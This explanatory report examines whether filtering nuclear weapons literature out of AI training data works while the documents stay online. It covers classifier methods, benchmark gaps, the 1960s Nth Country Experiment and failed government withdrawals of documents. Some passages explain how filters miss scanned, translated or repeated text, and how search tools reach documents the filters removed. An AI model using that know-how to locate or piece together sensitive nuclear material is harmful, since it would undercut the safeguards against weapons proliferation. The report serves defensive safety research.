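# Removing nuclear weapons literature from AI training data while it stays on the open web

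## Public nuclear weapons literature and the two ways it reaches a model's answer

Public nuclear weapons literature can reach a language model's answer through the model's training data or through web search. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen documents from the text a model first learns from, before training begins. Developers can use it to keep a model from learning about dangerous subjects such as nuclear weapons. But the documents stay on the web, and many models now have a search tool, so a model can still find a technical report that was filtered out of its training data and use it in an answer.

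O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this same problem in biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. The models lacked that knowledge, even after considerable effort to teach it back. But when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question, the models could use it. These findings don't look specific to biology, though it is harder to say how well the filtering result carries over to nuclear physics.

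### How a document gets into an answer

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of setting them. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, much of it copied from the web, and a training program works through it in small fragments. The model predicts each next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After hundreds of billions of fragments, the weights hold much of the information in the text, though usually not its exact wording. The model will probably retain a fact that many documents repeat, but it may retain almost nothing of one that appears in a single obscure report. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of text, to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests or specialise in a subject.

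The weights are normally fixed by the time anyone asks the model a question. The model also uses its context, which is the text in front of it while it answers: the user's words, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever its tools have returned. To use a search tool, the model writes a query, and ordinary software passes the query to a search engine and adds the results to the context as text. If a result looks useful, the model can request the whole page, which the software also adds to the context. None of this changes the weights, so the model retains nothing of the page after the conversation ends, but the user still has the answer.

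It also matters who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can check the question, the searches and the answer, and can stop any of them. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it in private, fine-tune it on any available text and connect it to any search engine. O'Brien and colleagues consider this freedom to modify the model the defining difficulty of open-weight safety. It is also why filtering attracts people who work on the problem, since the download does not include the monitor on the developer's server, but the downloaded model still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out.

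### What the open nuclear literature contains

The open nuclear literature consists of the unclassified and declassified texts on nuclear weapons that anyone may read. Very little of it is about how to make a bomb. It includes official and scholarly histories of weapons programmes, some of them quite technical, and declassified government reports, often with whole pages blacked out. Reactor engineering, explosives research and materials science make up a much larger share, mostly written for power stations, mines or other laboratories. The literature also includes policy writing, such as arms control studies, estimates of which country might build a weapon next, and accounts of what nuclear explosions do to cities.

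These kinds of literature overlap. Physicists who set out in the 1960s to design a weapon from public sources (discussed below) found clues in a 1960 policy report on the spread of nuclear weapons, which had a technical report attached. They also drew on the literature of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. Anyone choosing a model's training documents will meet this problem early, because a document's genre is a poor guide to what someone could learn from it.

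### Restricted Data

The open literature excludes classified information, at least in principle. The United States has a separate legal category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines to include "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The category also covers data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. It does not include data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

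Most American secrets are classified because an official decided to classify them under a presidential executive order. Restricted Data is classified under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification rules on it, which is why it is called "born classified". Other secrets can be declassified automatically on a set date, but documents that contain Restricted Data cannot. The Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary may even classify, in writing, information that a private person worked out without a government contract.

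The definition is too broad to apply literally, so officials start from a list of presumptions, also in the Code of Federal Regulations. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even for retired weapons. They presume that basic science, civilian power reactors (except enrichment technology), the general effects of nuclear weapons, and the date, place and approximate yield of American tests are not. Among other things, they must consider whether information is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility.

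A document can be unclassified without being public. *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (Union of Concerned Scientists, July 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American stockpile, responded to a records request by blacking out every word of an unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium. The open literature may also contain information that is still legally classified, because under the Code of Federal Regulations an unauthorised release does not by itself declassify anything. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that a passage containing such information is classified or accurate, because their comment could do more damage than the passage did.

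That rule is awkward for AI developers, because the people who best know which public documents matter aren't allowed to say so, at least not to a company without the right clearances. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, makes a similar but broader complaint in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* that developers without access to sensitive or classified detail struggle to work out what a dangerous capability would look like, let alone test for it.

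### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known attempt to find out what public sources can yield began in the spring of 1964. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed US nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists to design one without access to secrets. The US government was worried about the "Nth country", meaning the next state to acquire nuclear weapons and any that followed. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, has put together what survives of the story.

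Livermore began with two recent PhDs, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from Illinois. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. Their task was to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield, which nobody defined, for a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical support. They had to carefully avoid classified information, but they needed security clearances because any design they produced would be classified as soon as it existed. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not reveal whether they were close to a working design.

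The physicists had outside help, which complicates the label "open sources only". According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run a test, they described it in detail, and an intermediary took the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. Someone with only public sources could not get such results, though a government with its own test sites might.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time, or roughly three person-years of labour. The participants chose to design a plutonium implosion weapon, the type used against Nagasaki, partly because it was a harder problem. They believed they could have finished a simpler type much sooner. Two weapons experts who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist but that a real government might have preferred quick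 results. The participants completed a first design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", without detonating a device.

Accounts differ on whether the device would have worked. Dobson told a journalist decades later that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, had told the participants after their last briefing that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), concluded that the public had no evidence of a success. He pointed to unredacted fragments of Eby and Germain's critique, which show that Livermore's own calculations, using computer codes the participants did not have, disagreed with two of the participants' figures, and that the reviewers thought confidence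 in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if anything.

The records that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 somewhat strengthen the evidence that the design would have worked. The main addition is a heavily redacted report on the classified briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to officials and weapons laboratories until the summer of 1968. In his introduction to the briefing, Frank said that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the participants had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department official announcing one of the sessions told colleagues that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". So the laboratory officially treated the design as a success at the time, which is stronger evidence than Wellerstein had in 2012. It seems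 likely that the device would have produced a nuclear explosion of some size, but nobody without access to the classified calculations can check how large.

According to the new records, someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have done as well, and Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively and chose its postdoctoral researchers even more selectively, and these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in Nautilus that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon.

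They produced only a design, and did not produce plutonium, manufacture a weapon or carry out a nuclear test. An appendix to the summary report estimated that a typical plutonium production complex would cost $60 million in the money of the day, need several hundred staff and cost about $10 million a year to run. Getting hold of fissile material is still the main obstacle for anyone who wants a bomb. Frank doubted that documents could convey much of even the design knowledge. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would expect the understanding behind them to be much harder to pass on. Historians of technology call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by doing the work, usually alongside people who already have it.

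Department of Energy reviewers withheld the bibliography and all discussion of the public sources the physicists had consulted, which is the most suggestive detail for anyone thinking about training data. Under the experiment's rules, every item on that list was open literature. Presumably the list is sensitive because it would show a reader which few documents matter among a great many that do not. Three very good physicists took years to select those documents and fit them together, and a search-enabled model might shorten that work. Experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted in 2025 raised a similar worry about AI systems that combine scattered public data, although their concern was the security of nuclear facilities, not weapon design.

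### Where a safeguard can sit

Marginal uplift is how much using a model raises a person's chance of success compared with using ordinary sources. A model that only repeats a report the person would have found and understood anyway provides almost no uplift.

A safeguard can act at four points between a document's publication and a model's answer. First, the publisher can take the document down, which governments have tried, with results that the next section describes. Second, a filter can remove it from the corpus, the collection of text that a developer assembles for training. Third, the developer can stop the model's search tool from finding the document or the model from reading it once found. Fourth, a separate program can label a question or draft answer as concerning so that the developer can block or review it. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*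 describes such a program, which Anthropic built with the NNSA for nuclear topics.

For a hosted model, the developer controls all of these points except the source. Once the weights can be downloaded, whoever runs the model controls the search tool and the output, and only the developer's choices about the corpus still hold. Even for the corpus, the Frontier Model Forum describes the effectiveness of data-level safeguards as an open research question.

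## Why the documents stay online after attempts to withdraw them

American officials have tried more than once to take sensitive nuclear literature off the web, but only after people had time to copy it. Los Alamos National Laboratory withdrew thousands of technical reports after the attacks of September 2001, but outsiders had already copied many of them and put them back online. In 2006 the government closed a portal of captured Iraqi papers, a few of them about nuclear weapons, after the papers had been available to download for months. If governments could remove this literature from the web, a search tool would have nothing to fetch, and filtering the training data would be most of the job.

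### The Los Alamos technical reports

In 1997 Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began putting thousands of unclassified reports on its public website (Federation of American Scientists, 2004). Many had little to do with weapons. One reviewed criticality accidents, in which a nuclear chain reaction starts by mistake. Another looked into the story that the physicist Enrico Fermi once asked why no extraterrestrials had turned up on Earth.

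Los Alamos began restricting public access to its reports in the autumn of 2001. A user whose downloads had failed posted the laboratory's explanation in a fluid dynamics forum thread titled *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (2001). It said that the NNSA had requested the change and that the library could not release any Los Alamos reports to the general public until the agency clarified further. The Federation dates the end of online access to 2002, so the closure may have happened in stages. The ban covered every report regardless of subject, which suggests that nobody had first identified the dangerous ones.

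By then two outside researchers had saved nearly ten gigabytes of the reports. The Federation, which campaigns for government openness, posted them on its website, where anyone could read them without asking the laboratory.

The laboratory kept refusing requests for years. Secrecy News' *Computing at Los Alamos* (2008) reports that in July 2008 a laboratory librarian, citing an NNSA mandate, refused a request for a thirty-year-old history of the laboratory's first computers. The history includes an early chess-playing program. Secrecy News, a newsletter that Steven Aftergood wrote for the Federation, got a copy elsewhere and posted it. The laboratory may have relented later. A 2013 Los Alamos library page describes a catalogue with links to most of the reports from 1943 to 2006. The page marks another database as open to staff only, but not this catalogue.

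### The Iraqi document portal

The Bush administration opened its portal in March 2006 to publish documents from 48,000 boxes found in Iraq. Congressional Republicans had pressed for it, arguing that public access could improve understanding of the danger Saddam Hussein had posed. *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006) reported that roughly a dozen papers caused the problem. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about sensitive nuclear information two weeks before the site closed, and officials quickly removed two documents.

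The rest of the papers stayed online. Officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, then protested privately to an American ambassador because they feared the papers could help states like Iran. According to *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006), the government shut the whole site only after the *New York Times* asked about the complaints. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence called the closure a suspension pending a review.

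Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006) points out that officials had already reviewed and cleared these documents once. Aftergood doubted that they mattered much. He argued that the basics of nuclear weapons had been public for decades and that people had raised the same alarm over one publication after another since the 1940s. He may have been right about the basics, but unlike him, the laboratory's scientists knew the classified designs. Although outsiders can't settle the matter, the scientists' complaint therefore probably deserves more weight than his doubts.

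It is also unclear how many copies survived. The site had been open for more than seven months, and closing it did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The publicity may even have made those copies more useful, because somebody who had saved a large part of the archive without reading it now knew that it contained about a dozen papers worth finding. The withheld reading list from the Nth Country Experiment would save a reader the same kind of search.

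### Where the copies are

An agency that withdraws a document usually controls only its own copy. Readers keep downloads, libraries keep paper and microfiche, and web archives save pages automatically. Foreign websites can ignore an American agency's request. Training text often comes from stored copies of the web, so a document can end up in a model's training data years after its publisher deleted it.

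Several withdrawals have failed simply because the documents were already in print. In December 2005 the intelligence historian Matthew Aid noticed that dozens of documents he had copied at the US National Archives were no longer on the open shelves. Eight of the reclassified documents had already appeared in the State Department's history series, according to *Decades-Old Docs Reclassified* (2006). L. Douglas Keeney had also found in the National Archives a 1958 Defense Department plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he published as a book. The archives later withdrew the original, but Secrecy News noted that anyone could still buy the book on Amazon.

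The government seldom uses its power to classify nuclear information that a private person has worked out. Secrecy News (2021) reports that it last did so in 2001 and calls the policy constitutionally questionable. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the power to information generated by people in the United States, so it does not cover a physicist publishing in another country. Under the same rules, officials may classify new information in a subject that the Department of Energy had previously declassified, but not if the information is already widely available in the open literature.

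### Why officials decline to comment

The weapons scientists complained about the Iraqi papers to the government rather than publicly. This is consistent with the rule that people with access to nuclear secrets must not comment on secrets that are already public.

In a staff briefing, the Department of Energy (2014) defined a "comment" as anything that would help an unauthorised person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. An employee may read a public web page that has classified information in its third paragraph, bookmark it, and email the link to a colleague with the note "FYI". Adding "Check out paragraph 3" breaks the rule against commenting. So does joking that a published bomb design would never work, presumably because the joke would help a would-be builder avoid a design that fails.

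Answering "no comment" can reveal a secret. Suppose a reporter asks an official whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries, and the official answers "no" for the first two and "no comment" for the third. The reporter can reasonably guess that the third country has them. The briefing recommends saying instead that weapons are or have been in a number of countries and that the official can't discuss where.

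Withdrawing a single document can have the same effect. If one report disappears from a collection of thousands, anyone with an older copy can compare the two and see which report worried the government. Closing the whole collection, as Los Alamos did, avoids this but also removes harmless material such as the chess program.

The briefing's definition of a comment includes any collection made up only of public documents that contain classified information, so it also seems to rule out giving most AI developers a list of the documents to filter. Cleared employees of an AI company could perhaps receive such a list, since the prohibition concerns people who lack a clearance or a need to know. They could not publish it, so outsiders would find it hard to check the resulting filter.

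### The case for withdrawing documents anyway

Withdrawal can still make a document harder to find. Aftergood told the Associated Press (2002) that the removals from the Los Alamos site left researchers with either "unnecessary labor" in tracking down a missing report or an incomplete product. He meant this as a criticism, but somebody trying to design a weapon would face the same obstacles and might give up or miss something important.

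Aftergood accepted some removals. *Secrecy Foe Joins U.S. Move to Scrub Data on Web* (Wolf, 2001) reported that his own organisation took down about 200 of its estimated half-million web pages after September 2001. In 2002 the government withdrew thousands of declassified documents after a newspaper story about biological weapons production, and Aftergood called that withdrawal "probably prudent". He also acknowledged in *The Age of Missing Information* (Aftergood, 2005) that reviewers had found classified nuclear weapons design information in records that were supposed to be declassified.

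Search-enabled models make withdrawal more effective in some cases and less effective in others. If the only remaining copy of a report is on microfiche in a library, a determined historian can still read it, but a search tool can't fetch it, so withdrawal could block a model completely. But one readable copy anywhere on the web may be enough, because the model can do much of the tedious searching that used to deter people from finding obscure documents. The Los Alamos reports came back as a collection on a public website, which is about the worst outcome for keeping them from a search tool.

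Withholding a document from the start avoids the problem of copies. The Frontier Model Forum lists tighter limits on sensitive public information as a possible safeguard, along with removing information from models and using classifiers. Its proposal covers the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials, including facility layouts, transport schedules and the configuration of security systems. Operators can change schedules and security systems, which makes old documents much less useful to a thief, but physics and engineering results from the 1950s remain valid. Tighter limits therefore look much more promising for site security than for weapon design, where the troublesome documents have often been public for decades.

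AI may also give officials a reason to release less in future. An article in Lawfare argues that analysts using language models could become good at guessing what a redaction hides, especially by comparing many related documents. A partly redacted report could then reveal more than its reviewers intended. A cautious reviewer would have to consider everything already public, which is slow, and might well withhold the whole document.

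### What historians and the public lose

The reports that Los Alamos withdrew had uses unrelated to weapons. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Los Angeles group, successfully challenged the relicensing of a research reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles, after pointing out that its core had a significant design flaw and could suffer an accidental power surge. The Federation of American Scientists says public access to technical reports played a crucial role in that case.

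People living near weapons plants had a similar complaint about the wider removals in 2001. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of groups from these communities, asked the energy secretary to justify taking down documents on the plants' environmental effects. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *CDC Briefs Community on Status of LANL Historical Document Retrieval* quotes the Alliance as saying that it needed this information to monitor compliance with air and water pollution laws.

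Historians lost access to records that had been open for years. One told Aftergood about finding 55 withdrawal cards, the slips that archivists leave in place of removed documents, in a box from a collection on the 1965 American intervention in the Dominican Republic. Los Alamos later closed its archival records to outside researchers altogether, because the private contractor that had taken over the laboratory had "no policy in place" for granting access. Aftergood reported that the laboratory turned away Alex Wellerstein, then a graduate student seeking its records on the history of nuclear secrecy.

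Arms control analysts depend on the same kind of access. The full text of the plutonium summary that the NNSA had blacked out became public in August 2026. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the summary's findings cast doubt on the agency's claim that the country urgently needs new bomb cores. The organisation opposes the agency's case for making them, so others may read the findings differently. But nobody outside the government could debate the findings while the summary was blacked out.

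### Removals in 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have publicly withdrawn or re-reviewed nuclear documents because of AI in 2025 or 2026. The State Department did remove some nuclear history, but gave no reason. A volume of its official history series reappeared online in January 2025 without 15 pages about Able Archer 83, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet commanders feared was cover for a real nuclear attack (Reader Supported News, *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*). In November 2025, the National Security Archive published copies of the deleted records in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

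The closest case in which AI was a stated motive involves weapons testing in general. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon office that tests new weapons removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. A Defense Department official attributed the decision to fears that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics suspected the department wanted less scrutiny, since it had cut the office's staff by about 74% the year before. Federal law requires the office to produce an unclassified report each year and the Pentagon to post it online.

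After the removal, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the reports were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17. They seemed to be gone to anyone browsing the site, but anyone who knew a file's address could open it, and search engines could still turn up many of them. POGO then published its own set of links. An AI model with a search tool could therefore probably still have found the reports.

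## How nuclear text is identified and removed from training data

A developer that wants a model without nuclear weapons knowledge has to find the relevant documents in its own copy of the web, including any that their publishers have since deleted. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It lists technical repositories, government resources and document-hosting services among the main sources, and gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). That is too much for people to read, so developers use software to sort it.

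A program called a classifier scores every document by how harmful its content appears. The developer picks a threshold, deletes the documents that score above it, replaces them with other text and trains a new model from scratch. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried this on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

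### Scoring each document

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier, which need vastly different amounts of compute. The least demanding scores each document by how densely names from a list of harmful CBRN terms occur in it. FastText, a simple program that also needs very little compute, learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighbouring words tend to appear in harmful documents. Neither method takes much account of what a sentence means. The list of names would presumably give a high score to a popular history of the bomb and a low one to a technical paper that never mentions weapons.

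The classifiers that need more compute use language models. For one classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on documents labelled harmful or harmless. For another, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, a written set of rules about CBRN content, which they call a constitution, and told it to flag anything that broke them. They also trained a "canary" model on harmful CBRN text and compared its predictions with those of an ordinary model. If the canary predicted a document much more accurately, the document probably resembled the canary's training text.

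Whichever method a developer chooses, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous nuclear text, by writing a list or rules or by labelling examples. Company staff can do this from general knowledge. Weapons scientists could correct their mistakes, but most of them aren't allowed to comment on secrets, even ones that are already public.

### Testing the classifier

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches. Precision is the share of the documents it flags that really are harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

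F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, which is closer to the lower of the two. A classifier with 94% precision and 94% recall has an F1 of 0.94, while one with 44% precision and 98% recall has an F1 of about 0.61. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give the second pair of figures for the biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built, and say that it led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. A classifier with a low F1 can still be a sensible choice if missing a dangerous document is much worse than losing a harmless one.

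Anthropic had no labelled documents to test its classifiers on, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A version without the usual training to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules was best at telling them apart, with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model.

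Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried flagging documents with the list of names, which brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step gave the classifier with the best test score but worked less well in practice. A model trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The slight rise may be due to chance, but the added step clearly had not helped.

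Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in written rules, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from examples. Another possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents it then classified, and a clear answer to an exam question is probably much easier to judge than a long report with one worrying paragraph in the middle. A high F1 on synthetic text is weak evidence of how well a filter will work, so the researchers had to train models to find out.

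### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold on the classifier's score catches more harmful documents but also deletes more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported their main result at 0.939, which is close to the F1 of 0.94 only by coincidence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of the training text. They found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer lowers the threshold and has enough computing power for training.

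A filter can remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones because almost everything on the web is harmless. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 100,000 contain nuclear weapons information worth removing. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would remove 95,000 of the targeted documents and about 10 million others, so more than 99% of the deleted documents would be harmless.

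A nuclear filter would probably remove documents about reactor engineering, radiation medicine and arms control by mistake. A developer could easily spare 10 million documents chosen at random from a billion, but losing that many from these subjects could make the model noticeably worse at them while barely changing its average scores.

### Replacing the text and training again

Chen and colleagues built the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Otherwise, the model trained on filtered data might have scored lower just because it had less training data. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on each dataset, and compared the models' scores.

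A developer that misses a document during filtering would have to retrain the model from scratch, because it is hard to remove what a model has already learned. Methods for removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, often leave it recoverable or damage other abilities. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. A company that finds missed documents after such an expensive run is unlikely to repeat it.

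In Anthropic's experiment, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this drop of 2.9 percentage points a 33% reduction, which is the reduction in accuracy above chance. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score about 25%, and only accuracy above that suggests knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above it, about a third less.

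The calculation is reasonable, but it starts from a small number, and each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model was also weak, answering only a third of the questions correctly. The result shows that filtering had an effect, but it is less clear how large that effect would be in a model with a much higher starting score.

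At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in model performance in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, though the mathematics results varied erratically between thresholds.

### A test without nuclear questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), covers threats from biology, chemistry and cyberattacks but has no nuclear questions. The standard version has 3,668 questions, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The chemistry part comes closest to nuclear weapons, because Li, Pan and colleagues also considered conventional explosives when writing it.

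Anthropic aimed its filter partly at nuclear text but did not measure the effect on nuclear knowledge. The test of the classifiers didn't cover nuclear text either, because its harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, none of which are about nuclear weapons. The published scores could have looked much the same whether the filter removed nearly all the nuclear weapons text in the corpus or hardly any of it. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove, but they don't say how many were nuclear. Reading flagged documents also can't reveal the ones the filter missed.

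More than half of WMDP is about cybersecurity, which the filter did not target. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they left those questions out. If they included them, the effect on biology and chemistry was probably larger than the overall figure.

Even in the subjects it covers, WMDP measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. Li and colleagues wanted a test they could publish, so they wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information. They removed anything experts flagged as too sensitive, setting aside 122 biology questions. Two models later scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is fairly good evidence that the public questions are a usable substitute. Developers still use the public questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, relies on the 408 chemistry questions,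 with the caution that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

A nuclear version of the test would be harder to write in public, because a cleared expert who removed a question would be hinting at what is classified. A government laboratory could write the questions and run the test in private, but outsiders would be unable to check the score.

### Why nuclear text is hard to filter

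Much of the knowledge relevant to a nuclear weapon also appears in documents on other subjects. Reactor engineers need some of the same physics, and doctors use radioactive materials. Historians and arms control analysts often mention weapons, usually without explaining how to build one. If a filter deleted all of this, the model couldn't properly discuss nuclear power or the Cuban missile crisis. A narrower filter would keep texts like the Atoms for Peace literature, which the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found useful.

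Shilov and colleagues had to decide how much related text to filter out when they tried to remove biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because articles in those fields contain some biology. A developer filtering out nuclear weapons text would similarly have to decide whether to remove reactor physics, whatever threshold its classifier used.

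There is also a political objection. *Position* (2026) accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building tools for censors. According to the paper, keyword lists and blocked websites can easily remove particular facts or historical events, while filters that use a trained model can remove more abstract ideas and even viewpoints. A nuclear filter might remove some of this material by accident, because accounts of the harm from weapons testing and criticism of a government's nuclear policy are full of the words that a crude filter would look for.

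Some of these problems arise because filters judge whole documents. If a 300-page history has two pages of technical detail, a document filter must delete or keep the whole book. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to learn much that was dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving related biology. Filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, with less damage to biology.

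Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When trained on token-filtered data, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering looks well suited to declassified histories, but Rathi and Radford did not test it on nuclear text, and technical knowledge spread thinly through a whole report would be harder to remove than a single passage.

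Many old reports exist only as scans of typed pages, and the software that converts them to text misreads words and mangles equations. A keyword list will miss a misspelled keyword, and a classifier trained on clean text may do badly on a garbled page. Some pages may never be converted to text at all. OpenAI's training data for GPT-6 Astra includes images that contain writing, which a filter that checked only text files would miss.

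The same training data covers the official languages of the EU and many others. Countries other than the United States have published on nuclear physics for decades, and people translate and summarise American reports. A classifier trained mostly on English examples could miss a Russian or French version of a document it would easily catch in English.

Repetition makes all these errors more serious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear fact appears in 200 documents and the filter catches 95% of them. A model may well learn the fact from the 10 that remain, and larger models tend to need fewer examples. Removing 95% of the documents could therefore remove much less than 95% of the knowledge.

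In a small-scale experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. When even a few got past the filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly. The effect might be weaker for nuclear facts. Every Spanish story teaches some Spanish, so a language is easier to learn from scattered examples than a single technical fact is.

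However, the missed documents would probably have something in common. For example, the ten surviving copies might all be scans or translations. Nearly every copy of a fact that appears mostly in reactor papers could survive, even if the filter catches 95% of nuclear weapons documents. An average recall figure may not show this, which is a good reason to test a filter on particular facts as well as particular documents.

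Shilov and colleagues propose a method that is less sensitive to missed documents. During training, text that a classifier has labelled as dangerous changes only a small, set group of the model's parameters, which the developer sets to zero at the end. Dangerous text that the classifier missed also tends to change mostly those parameters, so zeroing them removes much of its effect too. In the Wikipedia experiment, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter, but it slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. The model had only 254 million parameters, so it is too early to know whether the method works in a large one.

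### What developers say they filter

By most accounts, filtering training data is a common safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists it among the usual ways to limit what a model can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) includes it among five current practices for preventing CBRN and cyber misuse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) calls it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. Individual companies publish much less about their own filters.

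OpenAI filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using CBRN filters built earlier for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half. This is milder than deletion, because a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive. OpenAI's description of the filters does not include how much text they removed or what counts as nuclear. OpenAI then tested the larger gpt-oss model for dangerous ability in the three categories that its safety framework tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not nuclear weapons.

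Despite the filters, the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3% on the biology part of WMDP and 73.3% on the chemistry part, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 86.4% and 76.5%. This doesn't prove that the filters failed, since nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss-120b for comparison. The filters may have targeted a narrower and more dangerous set of documents than the test covers, and a capable model can also work out some answers by reasoning. But a CBRN filter reported in a model card doesn't guarantee a low score, even in the subjects that the filter's makers emphasised.

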